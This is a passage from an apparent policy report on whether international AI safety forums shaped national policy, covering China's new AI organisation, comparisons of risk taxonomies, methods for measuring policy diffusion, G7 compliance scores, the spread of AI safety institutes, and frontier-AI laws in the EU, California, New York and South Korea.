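On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its broad aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but a permanent headquarters could still matter because the summit series has never had one.

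Western specialists are doubtful. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a private discussion a week after the signing described the organisation as more of an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few African participants. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that ten of the 29 founders are African, about a third of the membership but less than a fifth of Africa's countries. The criticism about commitments is more persuasive, but a week was too soon to judge the organisation.

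The same speakers thought China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing models than by making diplomatic commitments. An institute in Nairobi or Jakarta can also use open-weight models to practise testing. But some speakers noted that Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure. If that continues, countries that rely on their models could have the same access problem Britain had with American ones.

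China argues for a UN-centred system while building an organisation of its own. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the case for the UN and criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. China has an interest in criticising them, since American controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The new organisation doesn't have to conflict with the UN, because its founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. But a small ministry that sends an official to the new organisation in Shanghai can't send the same official to the UN.

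The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. So both powers attract partners mainly by offering technology, and a country that wants to learn how to govern it may have to do so elsewhere.

### How Chinese institutions classify the risks

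Chinese institutions have published extensively about frontier risk, and much of this work would be familiar to anyone in the Network. The Network's guide covers methods and doesn't classify risks, so the table compares the Chinese categories with what Network members tested together and with two documents that many of them use.

| Document or activity | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| World Internet Conference report, November 2026 | Misuse and crime; false information; failures in critical systems; long-term effects on thinking and society; catastrophic and existential risks |
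| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Risks inside the technology, risks from its use, and wider "derivative" risks, with a separate scheme for agents |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | Detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks |
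| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| The Network's joint tests in 2025 | Crime, privacy, intellectual property, fraud, data leaks and hacking |

Both sides name biological threats and loss of control as risks, although the Network's joint exercises in 2025 covered neither. They also recommend similar responses. The World Internet Conference group wants developers to guard against widespread, hard-to-reverse harms by testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. These measures make up much of what companies promised in Seoul, although China did not sign any of the agreements made there.

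Chinese and Western experts may not have reached the same conclusions independently, because they worked together on the 2026 report. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and SaferAI, the group that graded Western companies' frameworks. The report cites METR and the International AI Safety Report. China's exclusion from the Network therefore hasn't kept Chinese researchers from drawing on methods that others publish, and ideas can spread without membership in a forum.

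The biggest difference is how the state uses the categories. Since 2023, companies in China offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that the models uphold "core socialist values". The 2026 report illustrates "information integrity" with a fake video from Ireland's presidential election, but a Chinese regulator could use the same heading to suppress criticism of the government. The use of the same terms is therefore weak evidence that countries have the same rules.

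Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules still mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes, but they see signs of change. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later that year, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 models that write code and rated two of them high risk. The rating was based partly on how often non-professionals could use the models to produce a complete attack, which is much the same question an institute in London would ask.

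Both sides miss out on each other's findings by testing separately. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results. Chinese testers, in turn, are unlikely to see Britain's findings on unreleased American models. In July 2026 the institute that had tested the code-writing models invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. This could help, or it could leave the world with two sets of tests that can't be compared.

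Chinese membership of the Network isn't realistic for now. One of the American institute's stated aims there is to counter authoritarian influence, and no government would give a rival the details of how a model breaks into hospital computer systems. Comparing testing methods on an open-weight model would reveal much less. Chinese and Western testers could run the same harmless puzzles with the same instructions and check whether their scores match.

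### Should the technical groups stay small?

People who prefer small groups can point to the Network's record. Its ten members listed their points of agreement in February 2026 and had a detailed guide by July. The UN Dialogue took about a year from its launch to produce a co-chairs' summary, which described in general terms where governments agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it difficult to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

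The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups had different jobs. Besides their number, the Network's members had the advantage of sending specialists to discuss a narrow subject. A large group of specialists might agree on a technical method faster than a small group of ministers would agree on policy. Size matters more when members share secrets, because each additional member could leak a dangerous finding.

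The opposing argument is partly about knowledge. The UN said in its announcement that governments with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Testers can easily miss harms they have never come across. The Network's language exercise left out Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which together have well over a billion speakers, but it included Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran is a member. A small group can therefore recruit people with local knowledge, but someone in the group first has to notice what is missing.

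The argument about legitimacy depends on what the group is deciding. A Brazilian tester has no reason to reject a sound method because Brazil wasn't consulted. But a threshold involves a judgment about how much risk people should bear, and Brazilians would bear some of that risk. Small groups of specialists should therefore be free to work out how to measure a risk, but they have a weak claim to decide for everyone how much of it is acceptable.

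Keeping these jobs apart only works if the larger group understands the measurements. A delegate who doesn't know what a 70% score means can be outvoted or misled. The Network could help by inviting a few outside testers to each joint exercise, without making their governments members. These testers would do useful work, as Kenya's testers have, and could explain the results when they return home.

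### Who speaks for people who aren't governments?

Including every government in a summit doesn't ensure that the people affected by AI are represented. Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit. France put some on a steering committee for the Paris summit but restricted access to the main event. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that India went further by including civil society sessions in the official programme and opening the summit to the public. But civil society groups weren't allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

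Security may explain that exclusion, but it doesn't explain why Hickok and colleagues found so little connection between the groups' discussions and the decisions governments made. They call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but seldom let it help set the agenda. They aren't neutral, because they work for organisations that want more influence and held their own event in New Delhi. But DFRLab also found that civil society and workers' organisations were poorly represented there.

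The UN Dialogue had more participants, with over 1,000 organisations taking part alongside governments. But they needed the organisers' approval beforehand, according to a participant's account in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The co-chairs wrote the summary, and only governments will negotiate the common understandings due in 2027.

Who takes part in the forums could affect what they teach. In the UN consultation, the groups that ranked safety first were all outside government, and these groups have the least say over the agenda. If ministers alone choose the subjects, they will probably choose capacity building. Whether that includes learning to test whether a model is dangerous will depend on who offers to fund it.

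## How can a forum's effect on policy be measured?

A forum has changed a government's policy if the government would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a summit, so researchers have to infer it. They usually start by looking for uptake, such as a forum's recommendation appearing in a national law. Uptake alone doesn't prove that the forum influenced the law, because officials may have had the same idea on their own.

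Political scientists have studied a broader version of this problem for decades. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that policy diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decisions, sometimes through an international organisation. To show that diffusion occurred, researchers first have to rule out the simpler explanation that each government decided independently.

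### Four reasons to copy a policy

A government learns when evidence from elsewhere changes what it believes about a policy. Suppose one country makes developers report break-ins by their AI agents, and its regulator then shows that victims are told within two days instead of weeks. Officials in other countries study the figures and propose the same duty. If they are learning, adoptions should follow good results and slow after bad ones, and the officials' papers should cite those results. A government can also learn that a policy is a mistake and reject it, which a count of adoptions would miss.

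*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes imitation, in which a government adopts a policy because of who else has it, from learning, in which it adopts a policy because of what the policy does. A government might set up an AI safety institute because the countries it wants to resemble have one, without asking what those institutes have achieved. The new institute would probably have a similar name and structure to the others but few people able to test a model. Simmons and colleagues cite a similar pattern in labour law. Many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

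Competition means changing a rule because another country's rule has made that country more attractive to investors or customers. A government might drop a plan for mandatory testing after a neighbour promises AI companies lighter regulation and wins a data centre. If competition explains such changes, researchers should find evidence of business lobbying and see governments reacting mainly to their rivals for investment, whether or not those rivals attend the same forums. A forum can reduce this pressure if it gets the rivals to act together.

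In coercion, a more powerful party changes a government's incentives with a threat or a conditional offer. For example, a country with leading developers might give an ally early access to new models only if the ally adopts its security rules. To demonstrate coercion, Simmons and colleagues would want to know who applied the pressure, whether that party favoured the policy, and what channel it used. If coercion is at work, the countries that depend most on the access should also adopt the rules first.

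Each of the four mechanisms can make a government more likely to adopt a policy after its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden tried to separate them by studying how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For example, they tested for imitation by checking whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour, and for learning by looking at how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the policy. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. Imitation faded sooner than the others, and small cities were more likely to imitate and less able to learn.

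The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study. Shipan and Volden couldn't measure each policy's success at city level, so they measured the opportunity to learn from it, but a city surrounded by adopters might have copied them without learning from their results. American cities also share a language and a legal system, which makes copying easier than between countries. Their finding about size is still worth checking for AI, since a small ministry with no one to test a model has little choice but to copy others.

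Forums on frontier AI exist largely to help governments learn, but learning in the full sense may be rare. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons concluded from research on economic policy that it requires more information than governments can realistically obtain and interpret, while they found strong support for competition and imitation as explanations for why policies spread. There is even less evidence on frontier AI. A ministry that copies a safety practice whose effects nobody has measured can't be learning from the practice's success, although it may have heard a good argument for it.

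### Why attendance proves little

Countries that attend AI forums differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their later policies. A ministry with engineers, lawyers and a travel budget can both send someone to a summit and draft a law. A host may also prefer to invite governments already active on AI. Attendance and the adoption of governance practices would then be correlated even if the forum had no effect on policy.

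In an invented example, 20 of 100 countries attend a summit. A year later, some of the 100 have adopted a rule on testing models. The table divides the countries by capacity, meaning roughly whether they had enough expert staff before the summit to write such a rule.

| | Attended and adopted | Absent and adopted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 50 points |
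| High capacity | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 6 points |
| Low capacity | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 72 (4%) | 21 points |

A host could truthfully announce that countries at the summit were six times as likely to adopt the rule, but differences in capacity could explain much of that gap. Of the 20 attending countries, 16 had high capacity, compared with 8 of the 80 absent ones, and high-capacity countries mostly adopted the rule whether they attended or not.

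To allow for this, a researcher can estimate how many of the 20 attending countries would have adopted the rule if they had behaved like absent countries of the same capacity. Absent countries with high capacity adopted it at a rate of 5/8, which would give 10 adopters among the 16 attending countries with high capacity. The rate for absent countries with low capacity was 3/72, which would give about 0.2 adopters among the other four. The expected total is therefore 10.2, compared with an actual total of 12. The difference is 1.8 countries out of 20, or about 9 percentage points. Averaging the gaps for the two groups, weighted by the number of attending countries in each, gives the same answer: (16 × 6.25 + 4 × 20.8)/20 ≈ 9.

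Even the adjusted gap of 9 points is fragile. It would have been slightly below zero if one more of the eight absent high-capacity countries had adopted the rule. The 21-point gap among low-capacity countries depends on one country out of four. Because there are few governments, and fewer still attend most forums, one parliament's vote can change the result.

Even a robust gap of 9 points would not prove that the summit caused the adoptions. Two ministries with equally good staff may differ in how much their ministers care about AI, and the one whose minister cares more is more likely both to attend and to legislate. Adjusting for capacity doesn't remove that difference. The gap can also understate the summit's influence, because absent governments can read the declaration and adopt what it recommends. And if researchers measure capacity after the summit, they may adjust for something the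 summit helped to create, such as a new institute, and so miss part of its effect.

Choosing participants by lottery would deal with most of these problems. Hosts won't choose heads of government this way, but a training course for model testers could use a lottery when it has more applicants than places. The organisers could then compare what the institutes of admitted and rejected applicants did over the next year. Getting useful numbers would take several courses, and the results would show the effect of training, which is only part of what forums do.

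### What the G7 scores measure

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tracked whether governments keep the commitments they make at G7 summits. Its analysts choose some of a summit's commitments and score each member on each one, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. They convert the average into a percentage, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

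*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and found an average compliance score of 80%. Members could get that score by fully keeping 60% of the assessed commitments and partly keeping the rest, so it doesn't mean they kept 80% of them.

Compliance scores for AI commitments look good. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts average compliance with the G7's 2025 AI, quantum and digital commitments at 91%. Kirton's long-run figure for G7 commitments on AI and quantum technology is 74%. *G7 France*, a publication on the 2026 Évian summit, reports a slightly higher average of 78% across all subjects.

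The 91% matches the average of six commitments in the report on Kananaskis:

| What G7 leaders promised in 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum science and technology | 100% |
| Work with poorer countries to close digital divides | 94% |
| Keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| Adopt AI to improve energy systems and supply chains | 88% |
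| Promote security measures that can withstand quantum computers | 88% |
| Promote training for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% |

Only two of the six are about AI, and both are about increasing its use. A government could score 100% on all six without testing any frontier models, so the figure doesn't show whether the G7 has changed how its members handle frontier risk.

Full marks can also be easy to get. In 2024, G7 leaders promised to work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions" for full compliance, such as funding research on how AI changes work, retraining workers or adding AI to the school curriculum. Seven of the eight members (counting the EU) got full marks and France got partial credit, so the average was 94%. A rich government with ministries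 for education and employment would very likely have taken four such actions in eleven months anyway.

The guidelines for scoring this promise don't require evidence that the summit prompted the actions. Analysts count only actions taken after a summit, but a government may have planned them long before. If a government approves money for retraining in April, attends the summit in June and opens the first course in September, the course can count towards its score.

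The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which sets out the method, also counts promises to continue an existing policy, on the grounds that such policies would normally lapse or receive less attention without a fresh promise each year. That may be true of some policies, but a study of the summit's effect would have to show it rather than assume it.

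The Global Governance Program also calculates an ambition-adjusted score to account for easy promises. It classed 12 of the 20 commitments from 2025 as ambitious, mainly by their verbs. "Promote" and "adopt" count as ambitious, while "continue" and "sustain" don't. Halving the scores of the other eight commitments cut the average in the interim report from 75% to 61%.

Before the halving, the unambitious commitments averaged about 70% and the ambitious ones 78%, so easy commitments, judged by their verbs, don't explain the high overall score. But a verb is a poor guide to difficulty. Promoting investment in quantum technology counts as ambitious and scored 100%, although rich countries have plenty of reasons to do it anyway. The commitment to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals counts as unambitious, although it was one of the few to promise a specific document that outsiders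 could look for. Members scored 31% on it, the lowest of the 20 commitments.

The reports are still useful because they publicly name the governments that didn't act. They would show a summit's effect more clearly if analysts recorded each government's plans just before the summit and counted only actions that went beyond those plans.

### What 74 national strategies have in common

Another approach is to compare many countries' policies to see whether they are becoming more alike. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 countries had one. They analysed 74 strategies publicly available in English, including updates, along with three regional strategies. They read each document for its goals, the means it proposed and the principles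 it endorsed, and recorded whether each element was present or absent.

Nearly all of the 74 strategies included support for national AI research (71) and the ethical use of AI (68). Most also aimed to build national capacity (61) and to become a leader in AI (59). Governments differed much more on other subjects. Only 23 strategies had a goal related to human rights, and 15 had one related to national security. Fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation.

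Counts like these show how common an element is, but convergence means that governments have moved closer together over time. The number of strategies varies too much from year to year to show much movement, with three from 2017 and 18 from 2019, a problem Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge.

The strategies' dates also limit what the study can show about frontier AI. Of the 74 strategies, 51 came out before 2023, so the summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 can't have influenced them. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future studies also look for safety frameworks.

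Even clear convergence wouldn't show that governments had influenced one another. An education ministry could decide to train more engineers without attending a summit. Governments may also write similar texts because they face the same problem, hire the same consultants or use the same fashionable vocabulary. Faveri and Bhasin say the causes of convergence in AI strategies remain underexplored.

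Faveri and Bhasin's regional comparison shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. They found that African national strategies matched the African Union's strategy more closely than European ones matched the EU's, and suggest that countries with little expertise in AI policy may have used the regional text as a template. That is plausible, but a regional body can also base its strategy on those its members have already written, and a country that published its strategy first can't have copied the regional one.

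A lack of similarity is just as hard to interpret, because governments adapt what they borrow. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared what information public lists of government AI systems include about each system, using 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Lists that started at about the same time, or in the same region, were not significantly more alike than others.

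Das and Guha wouldn't have treated a positive result as proof of diffusion either. They argue that researchers who want to identify how a policy spread need evidence of a relationship between the governments, for example that one copied another's template or gave it technical help, that officials belonged to the same professional network, or that policymakers recorded why they chose a particular design.

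### Five tests for a single case

Evidence of that kind comes from studying one decision closely. An investigator can check the timing, look for borrowed wording, review what the decision-makers have said, compare the country with similar ones that didn't take part, and look for other possible causes. Suppose a summit in May recommends that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a country that attended publishes a bill with the same rule in November.

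The bill came after the recommendation, so the timing is consistent with the forum having influenced it. If the government had published its plan in March, the declaration in May couldn't be the source, but the forum could still have been. Diplomats negotiate a declaration for weeks or months, and an official could have brought the idea home from a preparatory meeting. Timing can also mislead when a government waits for a summit to announce a policy it has already finished.

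Wording shared by a summit text and a bill is stronger evidence of the summit's influence when it is unusual. Suppose an investigator starts with a 25% chance that the summit shaped the bill, then finds the same odd definition of "incident" in both texts. If such a match would appear in 40% of bills that a summit had shaped but only 4% of other bills, the probability rises to about 77%. A match on the phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" is much weaker evidence. If it would appear in 90% of bills that a summit had shaped and 80% of other bills, the probability rises only to about 27%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a rare phrase would still be stronger evidence than a common one.

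The 72-hour limit itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summit and the country could both have taken it from the EU's data protection law, which sets that limit for reporting breaches of personal data. Wording can also pass from the country to the summit, if the country's diplomats put their government's draft into the declaration.

The people who wrote the bill may say where they got the idea, but ministers have reasons to misstate its origin. A minister may credit the summit to look influential abroad, or call the bill home-grown to please voters. Officials interviewed years later may misremember. Documents from the time are more reliable than speeches, but governments often keep them secret. An internal note from before the summit proposing a 30-day deadline, and a revised note from after it proposing 72 hours and citing the declaration, would be much better evidence than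 any minister's public statement.

If a country introduces an AI bill after attending a summit, comparing it with a country that didn't attend gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The two should have similar capacity, AI industries and legal systems, and ideally were moving towards regulation at about the same speed before the summit. If the second country introduces no such bill, the case for the summit's influence is stronger, though an election or a change of minister could also explain the difference. If it introduces the same bill, that suggests the summit made little difference, but its officials may have read the summit's declaration online and been influenced by it, in which case the comparison hides the effect.

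Rival causes are the hardest to deal with because there are so many. The country may have suffered a serious breach in August, or a company may have lobbied for one national rule to replace several local ones. Trade may also be the reason. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written before the EU passed its AI Act, described four ways European AI rules could spread. Other governments might copy them as a good blueprint, take them up after hearing them promoted in international bodies, adopt them because local companies already complied to sell in Europe, or accept them in return for benefits such as better trade terms. Only the second requires a forum, although officials could also come across the blueprint at a summit.

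Even when an investigator finds a rival cause, the summit may still have influenced the policy. A breach in August may persuade a government that it needs a law quickly, and officials may then use the recommendation they brought home in May. It therefore helps to look for the cause of each part of the policy separately. In this example, the breach might explain why the country has a law at all, and the summit might explain why its developers have 72 hours to report an incident rather than 30 days.

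## Did national policy change because of the forums?

The forums probably changed some national policies, mainly by giving governments a model for new institutions and details for rules they were already considering. There is much less evidence that they caused governments to pass laws. Most of the evidence comes from five cases: the spread of AI safety institutes, the laws that followed the Seoul company pledges, South Korea's AI Basic Act, Britain's slow move towards legislation, and American federal policy.

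Each case can be assessed by looking at timing, borrowed wording, decision-makers' statements, similar countries, and other possible causes. A forum had a strong effect if the policy would probably be missing or very different without the forum, a moderate effect if it shaped important parts of the policy, and a weak effect if it changed little beyond timing or vocabulary. These grades are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate most cases one step higher or lower.

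### The spread of AI safety institutes

Before November 2023 no government had a body called an AI safety institute. By early 2026 nine countries had set up or announced one or a close equivalent, and the EU's AI Office did similar work.

| Body | When | Known resources | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | £100 million for its predecessor | The Frontier AI Taskforce, from April 2023 |
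| US | November 2023 | About $10 million a year | A presidential order of October 2023 that gave NIST work on AI testing |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff | Japan's leadership of the G7's Hiroshima process |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year | The Digital Trust Centre, from 2022, which took the new name |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | More than 140 staff planned | The AI Act, which needed an enforcer |
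| Canada | Announced April 2024, opened November | C$50 million over five years | A package of AI spending in the 2024 budget |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024, opened November | 10–20 billion won a year, tentatively | A state research institute that now hosts it |
| India | Announced January 2025 | 20 crore (200 million) rupees at first | A consultation with companies in October 2024 |
| France | January 2025 | Draws on four existing bodies | Those four bodies |
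| Australia | Announced November 2025, opened early 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | A plan for mandatory guardrails, which the government dropped |

Britain, the United States, the EU and Singapore would probably have had something similar without the Bletchley summit, despite the impressive timing, for the reasons in the last column. Britain already had a taskforce testing models, and the summit gave it a new name and a launch date. The president's order created work for an American institute to do. The EU needed an office to enforce its law, and Singapore renamed a centre that had existed for two years.

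The summits are more likely to have led to the later institutes. South Korea's science minister said at the Seoul summit that his country would create one and join a network of them. France opened its institute less than two weeks before it hosted the Paris summit.

The best evidence that other countries borrowed from Britain is the names and functions of their institutes. Under its founding paper, the British institute was to test advanced models, do research and exchange information with others. Japan, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia all called their bodies AI safety institutes and gave them some mix of the same jobs, usually without regulatory powers. The name was new and unusual enough that its reuse suggests borrowing. Australia even chose it nine months after Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. ITPro's *Reports* describes the Australian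 institute as a copy of the voluntary British model.

Attendance wasn't enough to produce an institute. The nine countries in the table are about a third of the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the others had less money and fewer specialists, but that can't explain Germany and Italy, which in Seoul backed the plan for a network but never joined it as separate members.

The main rival explanation is that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made governments want advice about AI. That explains why they wanted testers, but not why so many chose the same kind of body. They could have given the work to a cybersecurity agency or a standards office, as governments usually do with new technology.

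The forums therefore strongly influenced the form the institutes took and their cooperation with each other. They had a moderate effect on whether the later institutes were created, and a weak effect on whether the British, American, European and Singaporean ones were. Some of the later adopters may have been imitating more than learning, since nobody had yet measured what an institute achieves. Australia's institute gets about A$7.5 million a year, which is not enough to fund much testing.

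### From the Seoul pledges to law

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and stay within their own thresholds. Three sets of rules on the same subject followed within 19 months. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California passed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. New York later amended its act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

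The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. The table compares that chapter and the two American laws with the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
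| Safety framework | Publish one | Write one and give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Publish one and follow it | Much the same as California |
| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk would be intolerable | Define levels of risk and criteria for accepting them | Describe how the company sets and applies thresholds | Much the same as California |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept within the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No equivalent | No equivalent |
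| Outside testers | Consider their results as appropriate; explain their role | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses them | Much the same as California |
| Incidents | Share information; no deadline | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

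The three laws clearly resemble the pledges but don't simply copy them. Only Europe kept the strictest Seoul promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act leaves it out. The American laws added deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Seoul text lacks.

#### Which came first?

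The duties in the AI Act predate the pledges. European negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and national ministers gave the act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The summit could have influenced the details the Code adds to those duties, but not the decision to impose them.

California also started before Bletchley. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023. The full bill, SB 1047, came in February 2024 and would have required developers to write safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed their report. It passed 16 months after the Seoul summit covered the same subject, so looking at SB 53 alone could suggest that the summit led to the law, but SB 1047 came before the summit.

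#### Do the laws cite international practice?

The forums did influence policy, at least in the wording of the EU's AI Act. The act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organises codes of practice. Recital 110, part of the act's introduction, lists risks that those approaches have identified. The first includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration.

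This is very strong evidence of borrowed wording, because the phrase is odd, the declaration came out five weeks before the political deal on the act, and the recital credits an international source. Recitals explain a law without imposing duties, so the phrase alone doesn't show that Bletchley changed what companies must do. But the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess all have counterparts in the recital's longer list, so the declaration may have had some effect on what Europe asks companies to test for.

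Another match is less convincing. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in the Seoul commitments. The wording in both could have come from the promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023, before any of the summits.

SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't mention Seoul, but the forums could still influence company practice through this clause. It would cover a future standard that draws on the Network's work, and California wouldn't need to hold a new vote. However, companies only have to describe how they use such standards, so a vague answer might be enough.

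#### Who gets the credit?

The California legislature justified SB 53 in the bill's text by finding that major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Most frameworks came out after the Seoul summit, so the summit had helped turn a habit of three companies into what a legislature could call industry practice. This is probably the best argument that Seoul influenced California, but SB 1047 already included a requirement for similar documents when only those three companies had them.

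Forums also reach policymakers through individual experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. The expert report behind SB 53 also cites the Safety Report. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento therefore had access to the science that came out of the Bletchley summit, whether or not they had attended.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state's law built on California's, which explains the similarities between the two laws better than the Seoul summit does.

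Comparing governments doesn't support the idea that the forums changed national policy. Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK all signed the Seoul Declaration, but none had a comparable law by late 2026. California and New York have such laws but weren't parties to the declaration. The two states are home to many of the frontier AI companies and have a tradition of regulating before the federal government does.

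The forums had a weak effect on whether these laws exist. They had a moderate effect on the content of the EU Code and SB 53, and a weak effect on the content of New York's law, because the state had a closer model to copy.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024 and passed a broad AI law that December, which took effect in January 2026. Its parliament's activity before the summit weakens the case that the summit led to the law, even though the timing makes South Korea look like the clearest example of a host following through.

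A South Korean parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier AI bill in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. That bill lapsed when parliament's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit. Its failure to pass in the weeks around the summit suggests that hosting did not create much pressure to legislate. The new parliament then merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act.

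Much of the act helps the industry by supporting research, training data, data centres and small companies. The government wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The act also sets obligations for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes developers of the largest models manage risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

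Some of this resembles the EU's AI Act, but Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts the common assumption that the EU was the model. He notes that South Korea and Japan focused on innovation and avoided the stricter European requirements. He also argues that legislators may deliberately build a local alternative, and that many countries lack the expertise to apply the European rules even if they want to.

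The best-known account of European influence is the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because the EU's market is so large. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, proposes a looser alternative in which governments facing the same uncertainty watch each other and copy selectively. He expects the AI Act to influence other countries more in this second way, partly because nobody yet knows which rules work.

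South Korea's law fits Crum's description fairly well. Its parliament adopted the idea of stricter rules for riskier uses but left out Europe's bans and large fines. For the largest models, the government set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which matches President Biden's order of October 2023 and is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. South Korea thus seems to have borrowed from at least two foreign approaches and fitted what it took into its own industrial policy.

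Crum and Almada both wrote too early to test their theories on much evidence. Neither theory depends on summits, although officials do watch each other there.

One part of the law, the provision that gives the Korean AI safety institute a legal basis, does suggest that the forums had an influence. No such institute existed anywhere in February 2023, so the subcommittee can't have copied the idea then. The minister's announcement in Seoul came seven months before the vote.

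Hosting a summit doesn't predict whether a country will pass an AI law. Of the hosts other than South Korea, Britain and India had passed no general AI law by late 2026, and France is subject to the EU's. Japan, whose government is similar to South Korea's, led the G7's process but hosted none of these summits, and it passed an AI law in 2025 that also favours innovation.

The summit had a weak effect on the AI Basic Act as a whole but a moderate to strong effect on the institute. The law came mostly from domestic industrial aims, and European and American examples accounted for more of the rest than the summit did.

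### Britain's long wait for a law

Britain has been more involved in the forums than almost any other country. It held the first summit, co-hosted the second, started the Safety Report and coordinates the Network. Yet in early December 2026 it still had no law on frontier AI. If involvement in the forums led naturally to legislation, Britain should have been among the first countries to pass such a law.

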